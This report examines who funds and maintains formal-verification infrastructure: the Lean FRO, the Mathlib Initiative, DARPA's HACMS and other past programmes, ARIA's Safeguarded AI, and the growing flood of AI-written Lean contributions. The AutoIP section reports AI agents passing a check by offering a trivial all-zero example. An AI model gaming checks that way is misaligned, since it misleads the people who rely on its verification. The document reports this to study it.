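Leonardo de Moura began Lean in 2013. For several years only one other person, a student named Sebastian Ullrich, added code to it, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). In 2021 the billionaire Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre devoted to Lean. A week later Convergent asked de Moura and Ullrich whether they wanted to turn Lean into an FRO. They launched it in July 2023, the same month volunteers finished moving Mathlib to Lean 4.

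Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* describes a five-year mission to improve Lean and guide it towards "long-term self-sustainability". Donations have funded the FRO so far. Simons Foundation International gave $5 million, and the other early donors were the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the philanthropist Richard Merkin and the charity Founders Pledge. Alex Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX Markets, gave another $5 million in July 2025.

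Companies that use Lean began to contribute in 2026. The AI company Harmonic announced a $300,000 gift in February in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. In July Amazon promised long-term support. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* describes this as the largest single donation in the FRO's history. The amount doesn't seem to be public, but it must be more than $5 million. De Moura also works for Amazon Web Services.

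The FRO doesn't seem to publish its budget either, but Gerko's gift gives an idea of its costs. The $5 million supports five engineers for three years, or about $333,000 per engineer per year, including any overheads. The FRO had already hired 11 people in its first year. At that cost per engineer, a team of 16 would cost about $5.3 million a year. The Simons gift would pay for that team for less than a year, and Harmonic's would not quite pay for one engineer.

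### Work that volunteers rarely finish

Before the FRO existed, Lean was a research project focused on writing papers. De Moura told the Simons Foundation that as the community grew, its members expected a better product, and that without the donations "it would be impossible to run".

The donations made it possible to finish a new compiler, which turns Lean programs into code that a processor can run. Work on it began in late 2022 but stopped until 2025, according to *The State of Lean* (de Moura 2026). The FRO then finished it and retired the old one. A volunteer can contribute part of a theory of polynomials and leave the rest to others, but a compiler is useless until it is finished. Much of the benefit was also hard to publish, since it consisted of old bugs disappearing and later improvements becoming easier. Even the FRO had put the work off, promising the new compiler in its second-year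 roadmap only if the staff had time.

The build system had a similar problem. It works out which files need compiling and in what order, and users mostly notice it when it fails. The FRO's engineers gave it a way to share compiled files between computers. They also introduced a module system, which lets one file use another without loading all of its internal details. The module system helped halve the memory needed to open all of Mathlib, from 6 gigabytes to 3. A change like this affects almost every Lean project, so someone has to stay on to deal with whatever it breaks.

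Lean's standard library is separate from Mathlib and contains basic tools such as lists, tables and network connections. Volunteers tend to add the functions they need at the time, while an employee can spend months making similar functions behave consistently and proving that they work. Markus Himmel, an FRO engineer, wrote rules for what belongs in the library and how good it must be.

Volunteers still do some of the difficult work. De Moura lists six releases that each reduced the processing needed to build Mathlib, by about 21 per cent in total, although other releases in the same period may have increased it. More than a third of the reduction came from a single change by an outside contributor, Jovan Gerbscheid. The FRO's second-year roadmap advised newcomers to start with less critical parts of Lean, because mentoring takes time from the core team's own work.

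### What the roadmaps promised

In its first year the FRO merged 1,545 pull requests and closed 406 issues. The number of monthly users rose by 49 per cent, and the number of Lean packages nearly quintupled. In its review of the year, the FRO also acknowledged that its staff had responded too slowly to new users, that the reference manual was unfinished, and that Mathlib had slowed down several times. One of the FRO's five measures of success was the ratio of a proof's length in Lean to its length in prose, but the staff found no reliable way to calculate it.

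The FRO promised the manual, a new website, the module system and a tool called grind, which fills in routine proof steps automatically, for its second year. All four arrived in 2025, though grind came out in August, a month after the FRO's second year ended. By January 2026, Mathlib used grind in more than 2,800 places. The FRO had also planned a chat assistant for Lean's editor, but de Moura doesn't mention it among the results for 2025.

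The third year, which ended in July 2026, went less smoothly. The table compares four promises in the Lean FRO's roadmap for that year with the entries on the same items in its next roadmap.

| Promised by July 2026 | Plan for September 2026 to February 2027 |
|---|---|
| A release candidate for version 1.0 of the standard library | Bring the basic parts "close to stabilization" |
| A code formatter in the editor | Release it |
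| A new notation for writing step-by-step programs | Complete it |
| A faster way for compiled programs to store some data | Design it, and start building in early 2027 |

The FRO made more progress on other third-year promises. Its publishing software can now produce PDFs and interactive web pages, and outside users are testing a version of Lean that runs in a browser. But the delay to the standard library matters more to anyone who maintains code in Lean. De Moura had told users in January that 2026 would be the last year of major changes to the language and this library. The FRO now expects to still be working on the library's basic parts in early 2027, so maintainers may have to wait longer for it to become stable.

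The FRO switched from yearly to six-monthly plans with the September 2026 roadmap because its field was "changing too quickly to commit to a plan a year ahead". AI has already changed its priorities. Lean FRO (2023), a presentation to users, listed a debugger as postponed. The staff have now decided not to invest in one because AI agents are getting better at finding bugs. They are working on tools for those agents, projects such as Tau Ceti (a library of AI-written mathematics), and extra proof checks after the kernel errors of 2026.

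Short plans are sensible for software that AI is changing this fast, but they are less useful to a company deciding whether to base a 20-year safety case on Lean. Almost all the evidence about the FRO's performance comes from the FRO itself. It shows that the paid staff did a lot of work, some of it late, but not how much of that work would have been done without them.

### Paid reviewers for a volunteer library

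The other half of Gerko's $10 million went to Mathlib. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that designs and runs programmes for donors, used the money to set up the Mathlib Initiative, which officially started in September 2025.

| Recipient | Amount | What Gerko's money is for |
|---|---|---|
| Lean FRO | $5 million | Making Lean easier to use and connecting formal proofs with ordinary mathematical writing |
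| Mathlib Initiative | $5 million | Extending the library and supporting the people who maintain it |

At the Lean FRO's cost per engineer, $5 million would pay five people for three years. Mathematicians may cost less than software engineers, so the money could last longer.

Massot (2025), in *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion*, called help with payroll, hiring and legal questions essential, since nobody in the community was competent to do such work "or even willing to learn". In the same discussion, Oliver Nash, who was answering questions about the Initiative, described it as a group of people whose job is to support Mathlib and its maintainers. The maintainers still decide what goes into the library. One user worried that outsiders would assume otherwise, because the Initiative is the only legal entity with Mathlib in its name.

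Mathlib's review backlog is older than the Initiative. In *PSA*, Commelin (2022) told users in July that the review queue had grown enormously in a few weeks, and that the maintainers wanted a long-term solution that would keep working as the library grew. Three years later, in the roadmap for its first year, the Mathlib Initiative called the backlog, by then about 300 pull requests, the main limit on Mathlib's growth. The Initiative promised a team of research mathematicians who would make a first assessment of each contribution, review what they could and pass the rest to a suitable expert.

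Projects that build on Mathlib update at different times, so a new project often can't use two of them together. In the roadmap, the Initiative also planned common rules and software to help such projects update together. A library of physical models would have the same problem. If a pump library relied on the March version of some shared definitions and a pipe library on the June version, an engineer might be unable to connect a pump to a pipe.

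### The one-week target

The Initiative aimed to have reviewers respond within a week in 90 per cent of review rounds by September 2026. A round starts when an author submits a pull request or finishes the changes a reviewer asked for, and ends with the next response from a reviewer. This definition is fair to reviewers because it leaves out the time authors take, but authors care about the whole process, which can have many rounds. If each round independently has a 90 per cent chance of a response within a week, a pull request with four rounds has only a 66 per cent chance of getting every response within a week.

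It is uncertain whether the Initiative met its target. It had promised quarterly reports on the median response time, the size of the queue and the share of rounds that reviewers answered within one, two and four weeks. In 2026 Xie and colleagues still described review as the bottleneck on Mathlib's growth, but they quoted the Initiative's baseline figures, so their description is not evidence that it missed its target.

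Anyone can see in Lean Community's *The mathlib review queue* how long each waiting contribution has spent in review. However, the queue alone can't show whether the Initiative is meeting its target, because contributions that reviewers answer quickly soon leave it. Suppose 150 rounds begin each week, the rough estimate from earlier, and reviewers answer 135 of them in three days and the other 15 in ten weeks. That would just meet the target, but at any moment about 58 of the quick ones and 150 of the slow ones would be waiting. A visitor would see a queue of 208, most of it weeks old, and might well conclude that the Initiative had failed.

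The slow tenth could include some of the most valuable contributions, such as a new foundation for a whole subject that only two people are qualified to judge. Hiring general reviewers frees those two from easier work but doesn't increase the number of people who can judge the new foundation.

Donors have also put more money into new work than into reviewing it. Renaissance Philanthropy runs the AI for Math Fund as well, with XTX Markets as its founding donor. In March 2026 the fund's total reached $31.5 million, more than six times Gerko's gift to the Mathlib Initiative. The fund gives one- to two-year grants for projects such as new software, datasets and formal proofs. Fourteen of the 29 projects in its first round involve Lean, and some will presumably produce material that their authors want to add to Mathlib.

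### Who might pay after 2028

The Simons Foundation reports that the Lean FRO will disband after five years and become a nonprofit foundation, like those that support the programming language Rust and the operating system Linux. The FRO stated the same aim in 2024. Its current roadmap covers only technical work, with no budget or timetable for the change.

Such foundations usually rely on companies that pay for membership. To raise $5.3 million a year, a Lean foundation would need about 18 annual payments the size of Harmonic's gift. The $5.3 million is about 19 times what the seL4 Foundation's members paid in 2025, but Lean's users are much richer and include Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and several well-funded start-ups. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced major mathematical results with Lean proofs. The Lean FRO's timeline records no donation from either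 company, so there may be a lot of untapped funding, or many companies may be using Lean without helping to fund it.

Rust's example is only partly reassuring. By mid-2026, the Rust project's new fund for maintainers had raised only enough to pay just under three people for a year, even though Rust is far more widely used than Lean and already has a foundation with corporate support.

Amazon could pay much of the cost alone. Its promise of long-term support is the best evidence so far that Lean's users will pay, though relying on Amazon would leave Lean exposed to one company's decisions. Amazon wants software developers to use proofs, so it has a good reason to fund Lean's compiler and automation, but less reason to pay someone to review contributions in algebraic geometry.

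An endowment would give the staff more independence. To provide $5.3 million a year while earning 4 per cent above inflation, it would need about $133 million, a third of what Convergent had raised for all its FROs. Nobody appears to have offered this, and a donor with that much money might prefer to start three new FROs.

Public money is another possibility. In late 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced Tech Labs, a pilot programme of up to $1 billion for independent research organisations. Rodriques hopes it will support open-source work that businesses have no reason to fund, and thinks government can offer more predictable money than philanthropists do. But the NSF designed the pilot to launch and expand new organisations, so it may suit a new FRO for physical models better than an old one that mainly needs money for upkeep. The NSF already funds an institute at Carnegie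 Mellon for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, and a university like this could perhaps employ some of Lean's engineers.

Other FROs provide little guidance on how to pay for a free proof assistant. Marblestone told FAS that a small number had become new nonprofits and that the first major commercial spin-outs would follow soon. But most of the FROs he describes produce data, instruments or laboratory methods, which a company can sell or a scientist can use without monthly updates.

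The Mathlib Initiative has no fixed closing date. According to Nash, it can stay inside Renaissance Philanthropy indefinitely or become an independent nonprofit. Staying would save it the cost of a separate administration, but someone would still have to replace Gerko's $5 million when it runs out. Lean Community's *Mathlib's values* commits the volunteer maintainers to keeping all accepted code working indefinitely. If the Initiative's reviewers get more code accepted and then lose their jobs, the volunteers will have a larger library to maintain with less help.

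## What remains after a government research programme ends

Lean's engineers have until 2028 to find a new source of income. The teams in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British funding agency ARIA, have only until the end of 2027. They are building tools for writing, storing and checking world models, and ARIA doesn't seem to have decided who will maintain the tools afterwards. Earlier programmes in the United States and Germany had the same problem. Some of their tools are still in use, while others seem to have had no maintainer for years.

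### A helicopter that withstood its attackers

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) ran from August 2012 to April 2017. It paid researchers to write vehicle software with proofs that ruled out whole classes of attack. *The HACMS program* (2017), by its managers Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, describes how professional attackers first took over a small quadcopter in mid-flight. After the researchers rewrote much of its software, the attackers had the new source code and six weeks to break in, but failed to do so.

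For the next test, DARPA also gave the attackers full control of the part of the onboard computer that ran an ordinary Linux program for a camera. They destroyed the camera program but couldn't disturb the flight, because seL4 kept it separate from the flight software. Boeing set up the software of its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots, in a similar way. The attackers couldn't break into the helicopter's software either, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

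According to the seL4 Foundation, DARPA's leaders chose HACMS in 2023 as their most impactful programme of the previous ten years. But its success in tests did not ensure that everything it had paid for would last.

### What became of the HACMS tools

seL4 has done best. Its main proof was three years old when HACMS began, and Fisher and colleagues write that seL4 and CompCert were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the programme at all. HACMS gave seL4 a convincing demonstration and paid for further development. Its upkeep now depends on membership fees and on contracts with governments and companies.

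Two design tools, AGREE and Resolute, also outlived the programme. The avionics company Rockwell Collins, now Collins Aerospace, built them with the University of Minnesota. In AGREE, an engineer states what each component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, and the tool checks whether the guarantees together imply a property of the whole system. For the water tank, the pump would guarantee a flow of at most 3 litres a second, and the controller would assume the same limit. If someone fitted a pump that guaranteed at most 7, AGREE would report the mismatch. A library of formal models would need a similar check to show which models can safely be combined.

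Collins took both tools into CASE, a later DARPA programme, where they became part of a larger toolset called BriefCASE. The company has also kept working with seL4. According to slides from 2025, it planned to run one part of its autonomous vehicle software on seL4 and to add more once the kernel was ready to support several processor cores.

DARPA kept funding some groups after HACMS ended. *SMACCM*, an account of HACMS by the seL4 group Trustworthy Systems, puts the aircraft team's budget at $18 million over four and a half years and reports that the group also went on to CASE. Kansas State University has also worked on seL4 for years through several DARPA projects, according to the seL4 Foundation.

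Other outputs had no such successor. The software company Galois created Ivory, a programming language that rules out a common class of memory errors, and Tower, which describes how the tasks in a program connect. Early in the programme, Galois' *SMACCMPilot* presented a quadcopter autopilot written in Ivory as the main application of this work. All three are open source, but they seem to have had little public development since HACMS ended.

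Galois is still in business, so the lack of a company can't explain this. A drone maker who wanted a free autopilot could already use ArduCopter, which the HACMS team had started from. ArduCopter had far more users and didn't require learning Ivory. The research quadcopter was also based on a model from 3D Robotics, which left the consumer drone market at about the time the programme ended.

Something similar seems to have happened to eChronos, the seL4 group's other operating system. The group built it for small processors that lack the hardware to keep programs apart, and made it open source in 2015. Before eChronos was ready, the team had used a free alternative, FreeRTOS. Amazon took over FreeRTOS in 2017, so eChronos, backed by a research group, was then competing with a system backed by a rich company. The group lost its employer in 2021.

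Less is public about the ground vehicles. A team led by HRL, an industrial research laboratory, developed tools to help non-experts combine verified and unverified software, and demonstrated them on a US Army robot and a heavy truck. These tools have no obvious public successor. Boeing's helicopter software is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone still maintains it.

In the last phase of HACMS, researchers prepared for what would follow by studying how its methods could help with military robots, transport vehicles, ships' control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Each study ended in a report, and some included a small demonstration. Fisher and her co-managers hoped that military buyers would start to require proofs, and that suppliers would then use their new skills on civilian products such as insulin pumps. Nearly a decade later, Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to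 Proving Them Gone* (2026) still calls formal methods "a specialist's instrument". A satellite maker can learn from a study which tool would help, but has little reason to pay for it until a customer asks for proofs.

### DeepSpec and Verisoft

In 2016 the US National Science Foundation gave researchers at Princeton, Yale, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania $10 million over five years for a project called DeepSpec. The researchers wanted verified compilers, operating systems and other components to fit together, so that the guarantee proved for one could serve as an assumption in the proof of the next.

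One of DeepSpec's products is the Verified Software Toolchain, a Princeton system for proving C programs correct using CompCert's definition of C. University researchers still maintain it, and the Rocq Platform has distributed it with other packages. Another is Fiat Cryptography, partly funded by DeepSpec at MIT, which generates arithmetic code for encryption along with a proof that the code is correct. Google uses this code in the encryption library behind its Chrome browser, so it has a reason to get faults fixed and the money to do so.

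DeepSpec also supported new volumes of *Software Foundations*, a free online textbook in which students prove theorems in Rocq. Many of its maintainers also teach from it. If a new version of Rocq breaks an exercise, they find out when the next course begins, and fixing it is part of the job a university already pays them to do.

Two researchers from the Yale group that built CertiKOS, a verified operating-system kernel, founded CertiK, a company that checks the security of blockchain software. The company has prospered, but the kernel seems to have no regularly updated public version. The commercial value lay in the researchers' skills and reputation, which they could take to a new market without the kernel.

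Verisoft, a German government project, began in 2003 and continued until 2010 under the name Verisoft XT. Researchers led from Saarland University set out to verify a complete computer system, from the processor through the compiler and operating system to the applications. They verified large parts of it, but on a processor and in a version of C that they had designed themselves. No business outside the project relied on either, and most of the proofs seem never to have been updated for newer versions of their proof assistants.

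A small part of Verisoft is still in use. Norbert Schirmer, then a doctoral student in Munich, wrote Simpl, a general framework for proving programs correct in Isabelle. He put it in the Archive of Formal Proofs, and the seL4 team based its proofs about C code on Simpl. Whoever changes Isabelle therefore has to keep Simpl working, and seL4's maintainers would notice at once if it broke.

| Programme | Output | Who seems to look after it | Main source of support |
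|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS | seL4 | Its foundation, UNSW and Proofcraft | Fees and contracts |
| HACMS | AGREE and Resolute | Collins and university partners | Later DARPA projects |
| HACMS | Ivory, Tower and the autopilot | Nobody regularly | None apparent |
| HACMS | eChronos | Nobody regularly | None apparent |
| DeepSpec | Verified Software Toolchain | University researchers | Academic posts and grants |
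| DeepSpec | Fiat Cryptography | Its developers | Research funding and employers' time |
| DeepSpec | *Software Foundations* | University teachers | Academic posts |
| DeepSpec | CertiKOS | No public maintainer apparent | None apparent |
| Verisoft | Simpl | Isabelle's and seL4's developers | Their employers and volunteers' time |
| Verisoft | The processor, compiler and operating system | Nobody | None |

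### Why some tools kept their maintainers

Every project in the table that survived had users who would have been worse off without it, and most of those users worked outside the team that built it. An open licence made this possible but wasn't enough, since Ivory and eChronos were also open and did not survive.

Having an employer that already paid for related work also helped. Collins could develop AGREE because its engineers design aircraft systems, and a lecturer can repair *Software Foundations* when preparing a course before the start of term. A company's involvement helps a tool much less if the company has no continuing use for it. Microsoft developed VCC, a tool for verifying C programs, and Verisoft XT applied it to one of Microsoft's own products. Fisher and colleagues still listed VCC in 2017 among the tools that outsiders could use productively, but its development seems to have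 stopped years ago.

Adding work to a larger collection is the cheapest way to preserve it, but this suits only some kinds of work. Simpl fits in the Archive of Formal Proofs because it is a set of definitions and proofs. An autopilot needs circuit boards and test flights, which no proof archive could have provided.

These ten entries can't show how much each condition matters. Good tools attract both users and maintainers, so seL4 might have survived with fewer advantages, and Ivory might have failed even with more. The survivors also tended to be older. seL4 had a proof and a team before HACMS began, while Ivory had less than five years to become useful to anyone else.

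### The toolkit that ARIA is paying for

ARIA's teams are starting at an earlier stage than seL4's developers did. Ammann, who directs Safeguarded AI, wants the toolkit to provide a common language for models, a place to store models and proofs, and ways for people to inspect them.

The water tank shows why a common language is difficult. The water level changes continuously, but the controller acts only every ten seconds. The pump's flow could be anything between 0 and 3 litres a second, with no probabilities attached, whereas an evaluator's estimate of 2.8 ± 0.1 is probabilistic. Engineers have separate languages for most of these things. The theory teams want one foundation for expressing all of them and combining the results, and they are basing it on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and compose.

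The storage system would check proofs as people or AI agents add them. If someone changed the pump's figure from 3 to 7, the system should be able to identify which guarantee no longer holds, and it would recheck only the affected work.

People would use the third part to examine the assumptions behind a proof. It might show an engineer an example in which the tank overflows, or show that the model leaves out rain. ARIA also wants software that compares a model with incoming measurements. If the volume in a real tank rose by 5 litres a second with the drain closed, the operator would get a warning that the model was wrong. The software might find some errors long before a reviewer did, though in a fast-moving system the warning could come too late.

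In February 2025 the programme that Ammann now directs offered £14.2 million for the storage system and the interfaces. The storage teams were to get 27 months of funding and the interface teams 30, with a decision after 12 months on whether each should continue. Requirements included support for several kinds of proof certificate and a connection to Lean. Success depended largely on whether other teams in the programme found the results useful. That test is sensible during development, but it gives little evidence of demand after those teams lose their funding.

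### How AI progress changed the plan

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a nonprofit that would develop specialised AI for the programme. By late 2025, general-purpose models were improving so fast that this seemed unnecessary. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, recalls telling two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition at once, and its chief executive agreed.

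The £18 million went to the toolkit instead. Its scope grew from controllers for physical systems to software, hardware and other kinds of knowledge. Dalrymple expected AI companies to train their models on proof problems written with the tools, which would make the models better at using the tools.

ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, but it let the first-round projects finish. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of models of how those chains operate. By late 2026 Ammann's programme was putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

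This change makes sense if AI is about to make cyberattacks much easier, but it also makes the programme less likely to produce the models that guaranteed-safe AI would need. A team that verifies a firewall works mostly with programs and network messages, so it has no reason to model a pump or a patient. It can also test its software against attackers within weeks. Ammann's thesis of May 2026 still includes energy grids, transport and medical devices among the longer-term goals, but the programme has only a year left to reach them.

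### Who will look after the tools in 2028

Under the May thesis, all work on the toolkit is open source or permissively licensed by default. The 2025 call had required software to be released under both the MIT and Apache 2 licences, so that users could choose between them, and had also required a promise not to use patents aggressively. Anyone could therefore continue the toolkit without asking ARIA's permission. In this respect it is as well placed as any of the HACMS tools.

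The same thesis lists maintenance, documentation, standards, governance and contributors as matters to work out in stewarding an "open-source commons". ARIA doesn't seem to have named a successor body since then. On the programme's page in late November 2026, ARIA promised to turn the tools into open, usable infrastructure but didn't say who would run it.

Several universities and research institutes could take over parts of the toolkit, but their staff may need new funding to do it. John Baez, a mathematician, reports in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) that ARIA largely funds the British branch of the Topos Institute, whose model-building software, CatColab, was shown at a programme meeting. That branch could lose most of its income when the programme ends, just as the toolkit needs someone to maintain it.

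The theorists are also dispersing. In August 2026, Ammann's programme listed 22 theory projects, two by independent researchers and the rest at more than a dozen institutions. Seven had already closed. Many of these theorists have university posts and could answer a question about their work in 2028, but their universities have no obvious reason to pay them to fix someone else's storage system.

The toolkit's weakest point is its lack of committed outside users. In a 2026 letter, Ammann invited applicants to use "whatever AI and tooling" they could get, so the eight cybersecurity teams may well choose Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, which already work and have experienced users. AI companies could adopt the toolkit for training, as Dalrymple hoped, but they could also download the files without contributing to their upkeep.

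The terms for the cybersecurity projects deal with abandonment more directly. Under the call that Ammann's programme opened in May 2026, teams must publish their specifications and proofs but keep ownership of the software. If a team has taken no steps to deploy or sell it within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the code. This prevents a team from withholding useful work, but eChronos shows that publishing code doesn't guarantee anyone will maintain it.

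Those projects are due to end in November 2027, about when the toolkit's funding stops. The seL4 group had another DARPA programme to move to after HACMS. Ammann's thesis raises the possibility of another call for applications in 2027, but new applications would not necessarily pay for the toolkit's upkeep. ARIA's chief executive is now Kathleen Fisher, who was one of the three managers of HACMS and has seen this happen before.

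At the invented rate of £400,000 a year used earlier, five years of upkeep would cost 3.4 per cent of the programme's £59 million, and a permanent endowment would cost 17 per cent. Finding users may be harder than finding the money. In December 2026 Ammann's programme was still accepting applications for cybersecurity projects. ARIA could reserve some of the remaining awards for teams willing to build on the toolkit and report what breaks.

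## AI-generated contributions and the limits of human review

ARIA dropped its plan for specialised AI because general-purpose models were improving quickly. Those models can now write material for a formal library much faster than anyone can review it. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a July 2026 post on Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, describes an OpenAI model that wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. Mathlib's contributors had taken nine years to write 2.3 million, so the model was about 80 times as fast. In September Anthropic announced that its model Claude had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days, using 13 million lines. A reviewer reading 500 lines an hour (an invented figure) would need about 15 years of full-time work to read them all.

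### What a valid proof doesn't settle

Nobody needs to read those 13 million lines to know that the proof is valid, because Lean's kernel has checked it, and kernel errors are rare. That check is valuable. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

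But the kernel can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI*, describe AutoIP, a Lean library that AI agents wrote for them. It covers methods for working back from measurements to their causes, as a body scanner does. The authors wanted one lemma to apply whenever one space has more dimensions than another. The agents measured dimension with a Mathlib function that returns 0 for an infinite-dimensional space, so the lemma, though its proof was valid, didn't apply when the larger space was infinite-dimensional.

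A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions never hold. If one assumes that a pump delivers both less than 3 litres a second and more than 7, one can prove that any tank is safe. To catch such cases, AutoIP uses a program that requires two examples for every statement, one where the assumptions hold and one where they fail. A theorem from Clason's own lecture notes passed at first because the agents offered a trivial example in which everything was zero. After AutoIP began requiring non-trivial examples, this was the only statement for which the agents still used zero. Its main assumption turned out to hold only in degenerate cases, and the theorem was removed.

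### How the cost moves to reviewers

Even correct material may not be worth keeping, and reviewers have to spend time finding out. In *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization*, Paris (2026) told Mathlib's community about 28,800 lines of Lean written by AI agents and listed the parts that might be useful. David Loeffler, a number theorist, looked through the list and found that many of the results were already in Mathlib and others were statements without proofs. One of these had the word "True" where the formula should have been. Paris replied that the collection contained 981 proved results and that the unproved statements were intentional. Johan Commelin, one of Mathlib's maintainers, answered that such code is too easy to generate and that it wasn't clear why people should spend time reviewing it.

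Before AI, 28,800 lines would have taken someone months to write, so the effort suggested that the author cared about the result and probably understood it. A long contribution is no longer evidence of either. The maintainers of Linebender, a group of graphics projects, find that AI text resembles the work of a diligent contributor, so they feel pressure to give more feedback than the person's effort deserves. The project behind webpack, a tool for building websites, calls unreviewed AI output an "extractive contribution" because it requires design and review work from maintainers.

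A simple model shows how quickly reviewers can fall behind. Suppose they can handle 100 contributions a week, contributions arrive at random, and some reviews take longer than others, also at random. As long as fewer than 100 arrive each week, the average time from submission to decision is:

average time in weeks = 1 / (100 − arrivals per week)

If reviewers can handle 100 contributions a week and 90 arrive, the average wait is 0.1 week, or less than a day. If 99 arrive, the average wait is a week, so 10 per cent more contributions make it ten times as long. If 110 arrive, the backlog grows by about ten a week. After a year it would be about 520, and a new contribution would wait more than five weeks.

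Contributions that take longer to review cause delays, just as extra contributions do. If ten of the 90 weekly contributions take twice as long as usual, reviewers have the equivalent of 100 ordinary reviews to do each week, which is all they can handle. A few long, plausible and poorly understood contributions can therefore delay everyone else's.

### Mathlib's backlog and its AI rules

The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* reports that Mathlib had just under 2,000 open pull requests by September 2025, up from about 1,500 earlier in the year. Only about 300 were waiting for a reviewer. The rest were presumably unfinished, blocked by other changes, or back with their authors. On 13 May 2026, the Lean community's review queue included a proof of the pentagonal number theorem that had been in review for 112 days and some definitions for tilings that had been in review for 100.

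It is hard to say how much of the backlog is due to AI. Mathlib's backlog was already a problem in 2022, before AI could write much Lean. In May 2026 the queue included a contribution on polygons labelled "LLM-generated" that had waited 78 days, but other contributions had waited longer. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman found no statistics that track the trend, though maintainers report more spam.

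Mathlib allows contributors to use AI, but they must explain which tools they used and how, and must understand and vouch for all the code they submit. The maintainers warn that, as of March 2026, AI-written code misses Mathlib's standards "by a large margin". They tell people who don't want to learn to write Lean by hand that a pull request would take more of the maintainers' effort than it is worth.

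### Disclosure rules and closed doors

Other projects have similar disclosure rules. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, asks people to label contributions with substantial AI-generated content. When contributors are honest, these labels help reviewers, since AI tools make different mistakes from people. But a commenter in *I am concerned about LLM code in Python*, a discussion among Python developers, called such a rule "wishful thinking" because contributors can say nothing. Maintainers of TLA+, a language for modelling computer systems, circulated a draft policy in *Request for comment* that would allow AI-assisted code but require people to conduct all design discussions themselves. This would protect discussions about what a project's models should mean, but it would be no easier to enforce.

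The project that develops the Rust programming language adopted an AI policy in August 2026. The Rust Project's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) explains that the project makes decisions by consensus, and that its members will probably never agree on when AI is acceptable. The project therefore could not ban AI completely or allow its unrestricted use.

Some projects have been stricter. The data-transfer tool curl stopped paying rewards for security reports at the end of January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that fewer than one in twenty reports in 2025 had described a real vulnerability. Also in January 2026, the drawing tool tldraw began automatically closing pull requests from outsiders. Several other projects have stopped accepting outside contributions, according to ezyang (2026), who spent years helping outsiders contribute to the machine-learning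 library PyTorch.

Ending rewards removes a reason to send junk, and anyone can still report a bug. Refusing outside contributions saves more time at first, but a library meant to last for decades would gradually lose its source of new reviewers.

### AI systems as reviewers

If AI could review contributions as fast as it writes them, the backlog would matter much less. Xie and colleagues tested AI systems as reviewers using MathlibPR, a set of 15,895 versions of contributions to Mathlib, all of which compile. Maintainers accepted most of these versions, and contributors later revised the others or never got them merged. Each system had to say whether a version was ready, without seeing any reviewer's comments. The table gives the results when the systems had the most information, including automatic warnings and the contributor's description.

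| System | Ready versions recognised | Unready versions recognised | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 92.0% | 12.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 2.3% | 36.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 38.0% | 12.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.3% | 0.0% | 24.1% |
| Kimina-Prover | 0.0% | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Goedel-Prover | 1.7% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Random guessing would average 50 per cent. The scores are lower partly because "uncertain" and unusable answers count as wrong. Nearly 44 per cent of Claude Code's answers were malformed or late. Its usable scores ranked a ready version above an unready one about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for Codex.

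Codex was tested on 1,000 cases, half of which were unready. It rejected only about 83, about 60 of them correctly, and approved the rest. A maintainer might find its objections worth reading, but its approval is very weak evidence that a contribution is ready.

MathlibPR has no human scores for comparison, and some of the "unready" versions may have been good enough. The models tested are also out of date, and nobody seems to have published scores for the much stronger ones that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since.

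AutoIP used newer models and had trouble getting them to agree about quality. GPT-5.6 Sol raised about 300 objections to the code, and Claude Opus 5, which had written it, acted on slightly over half. A fresh session of Claude Opus 5 then reviewed the revised code against the same criteria and raised more than 450 new objections. A library that required an AI reviewer's approval might never finish reviewing a contribution.

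Reviews of whether formal statements matched the intended mathematics were more consistent. Claude Opus 5 judged that 17 of 224 statements did not match. After the authors put each statement in its own file, three rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 found one mismatch in total. This is encouraging, but nobody counted the mismatches that the AI reviewers missed. An earlier AI review had also accepted a definition that the authors later had to replace.

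*MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a miss. One of OpenAI's October papers concerns a two-dimensional shape, but the Lean version doesn't require the shape to be two-dimensional. An AI reviewer using OpenAI's Astra model had access to the whole project and still reported a match, although OpenAI's own notes mentioned the omission. Shen and colleagues wrote a program that picks out the definitions a theorem's meaning depends on. In this case it kept 24 of 4,550 declarations, few enough for a person to read in an afternoon. The researchers have also assembled 501 similar tasks for testing AI reviewers, but haven't finished the comparison.

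AI can also help with smaller chores. In *botbaki* (Morrison, 2026), Mathlib's contributors tried an AI reviewer on one pull request. It caught two mistakes, including a badly named lemma, and made two bad suggestions.

### Reading the statements and skipping the proofs

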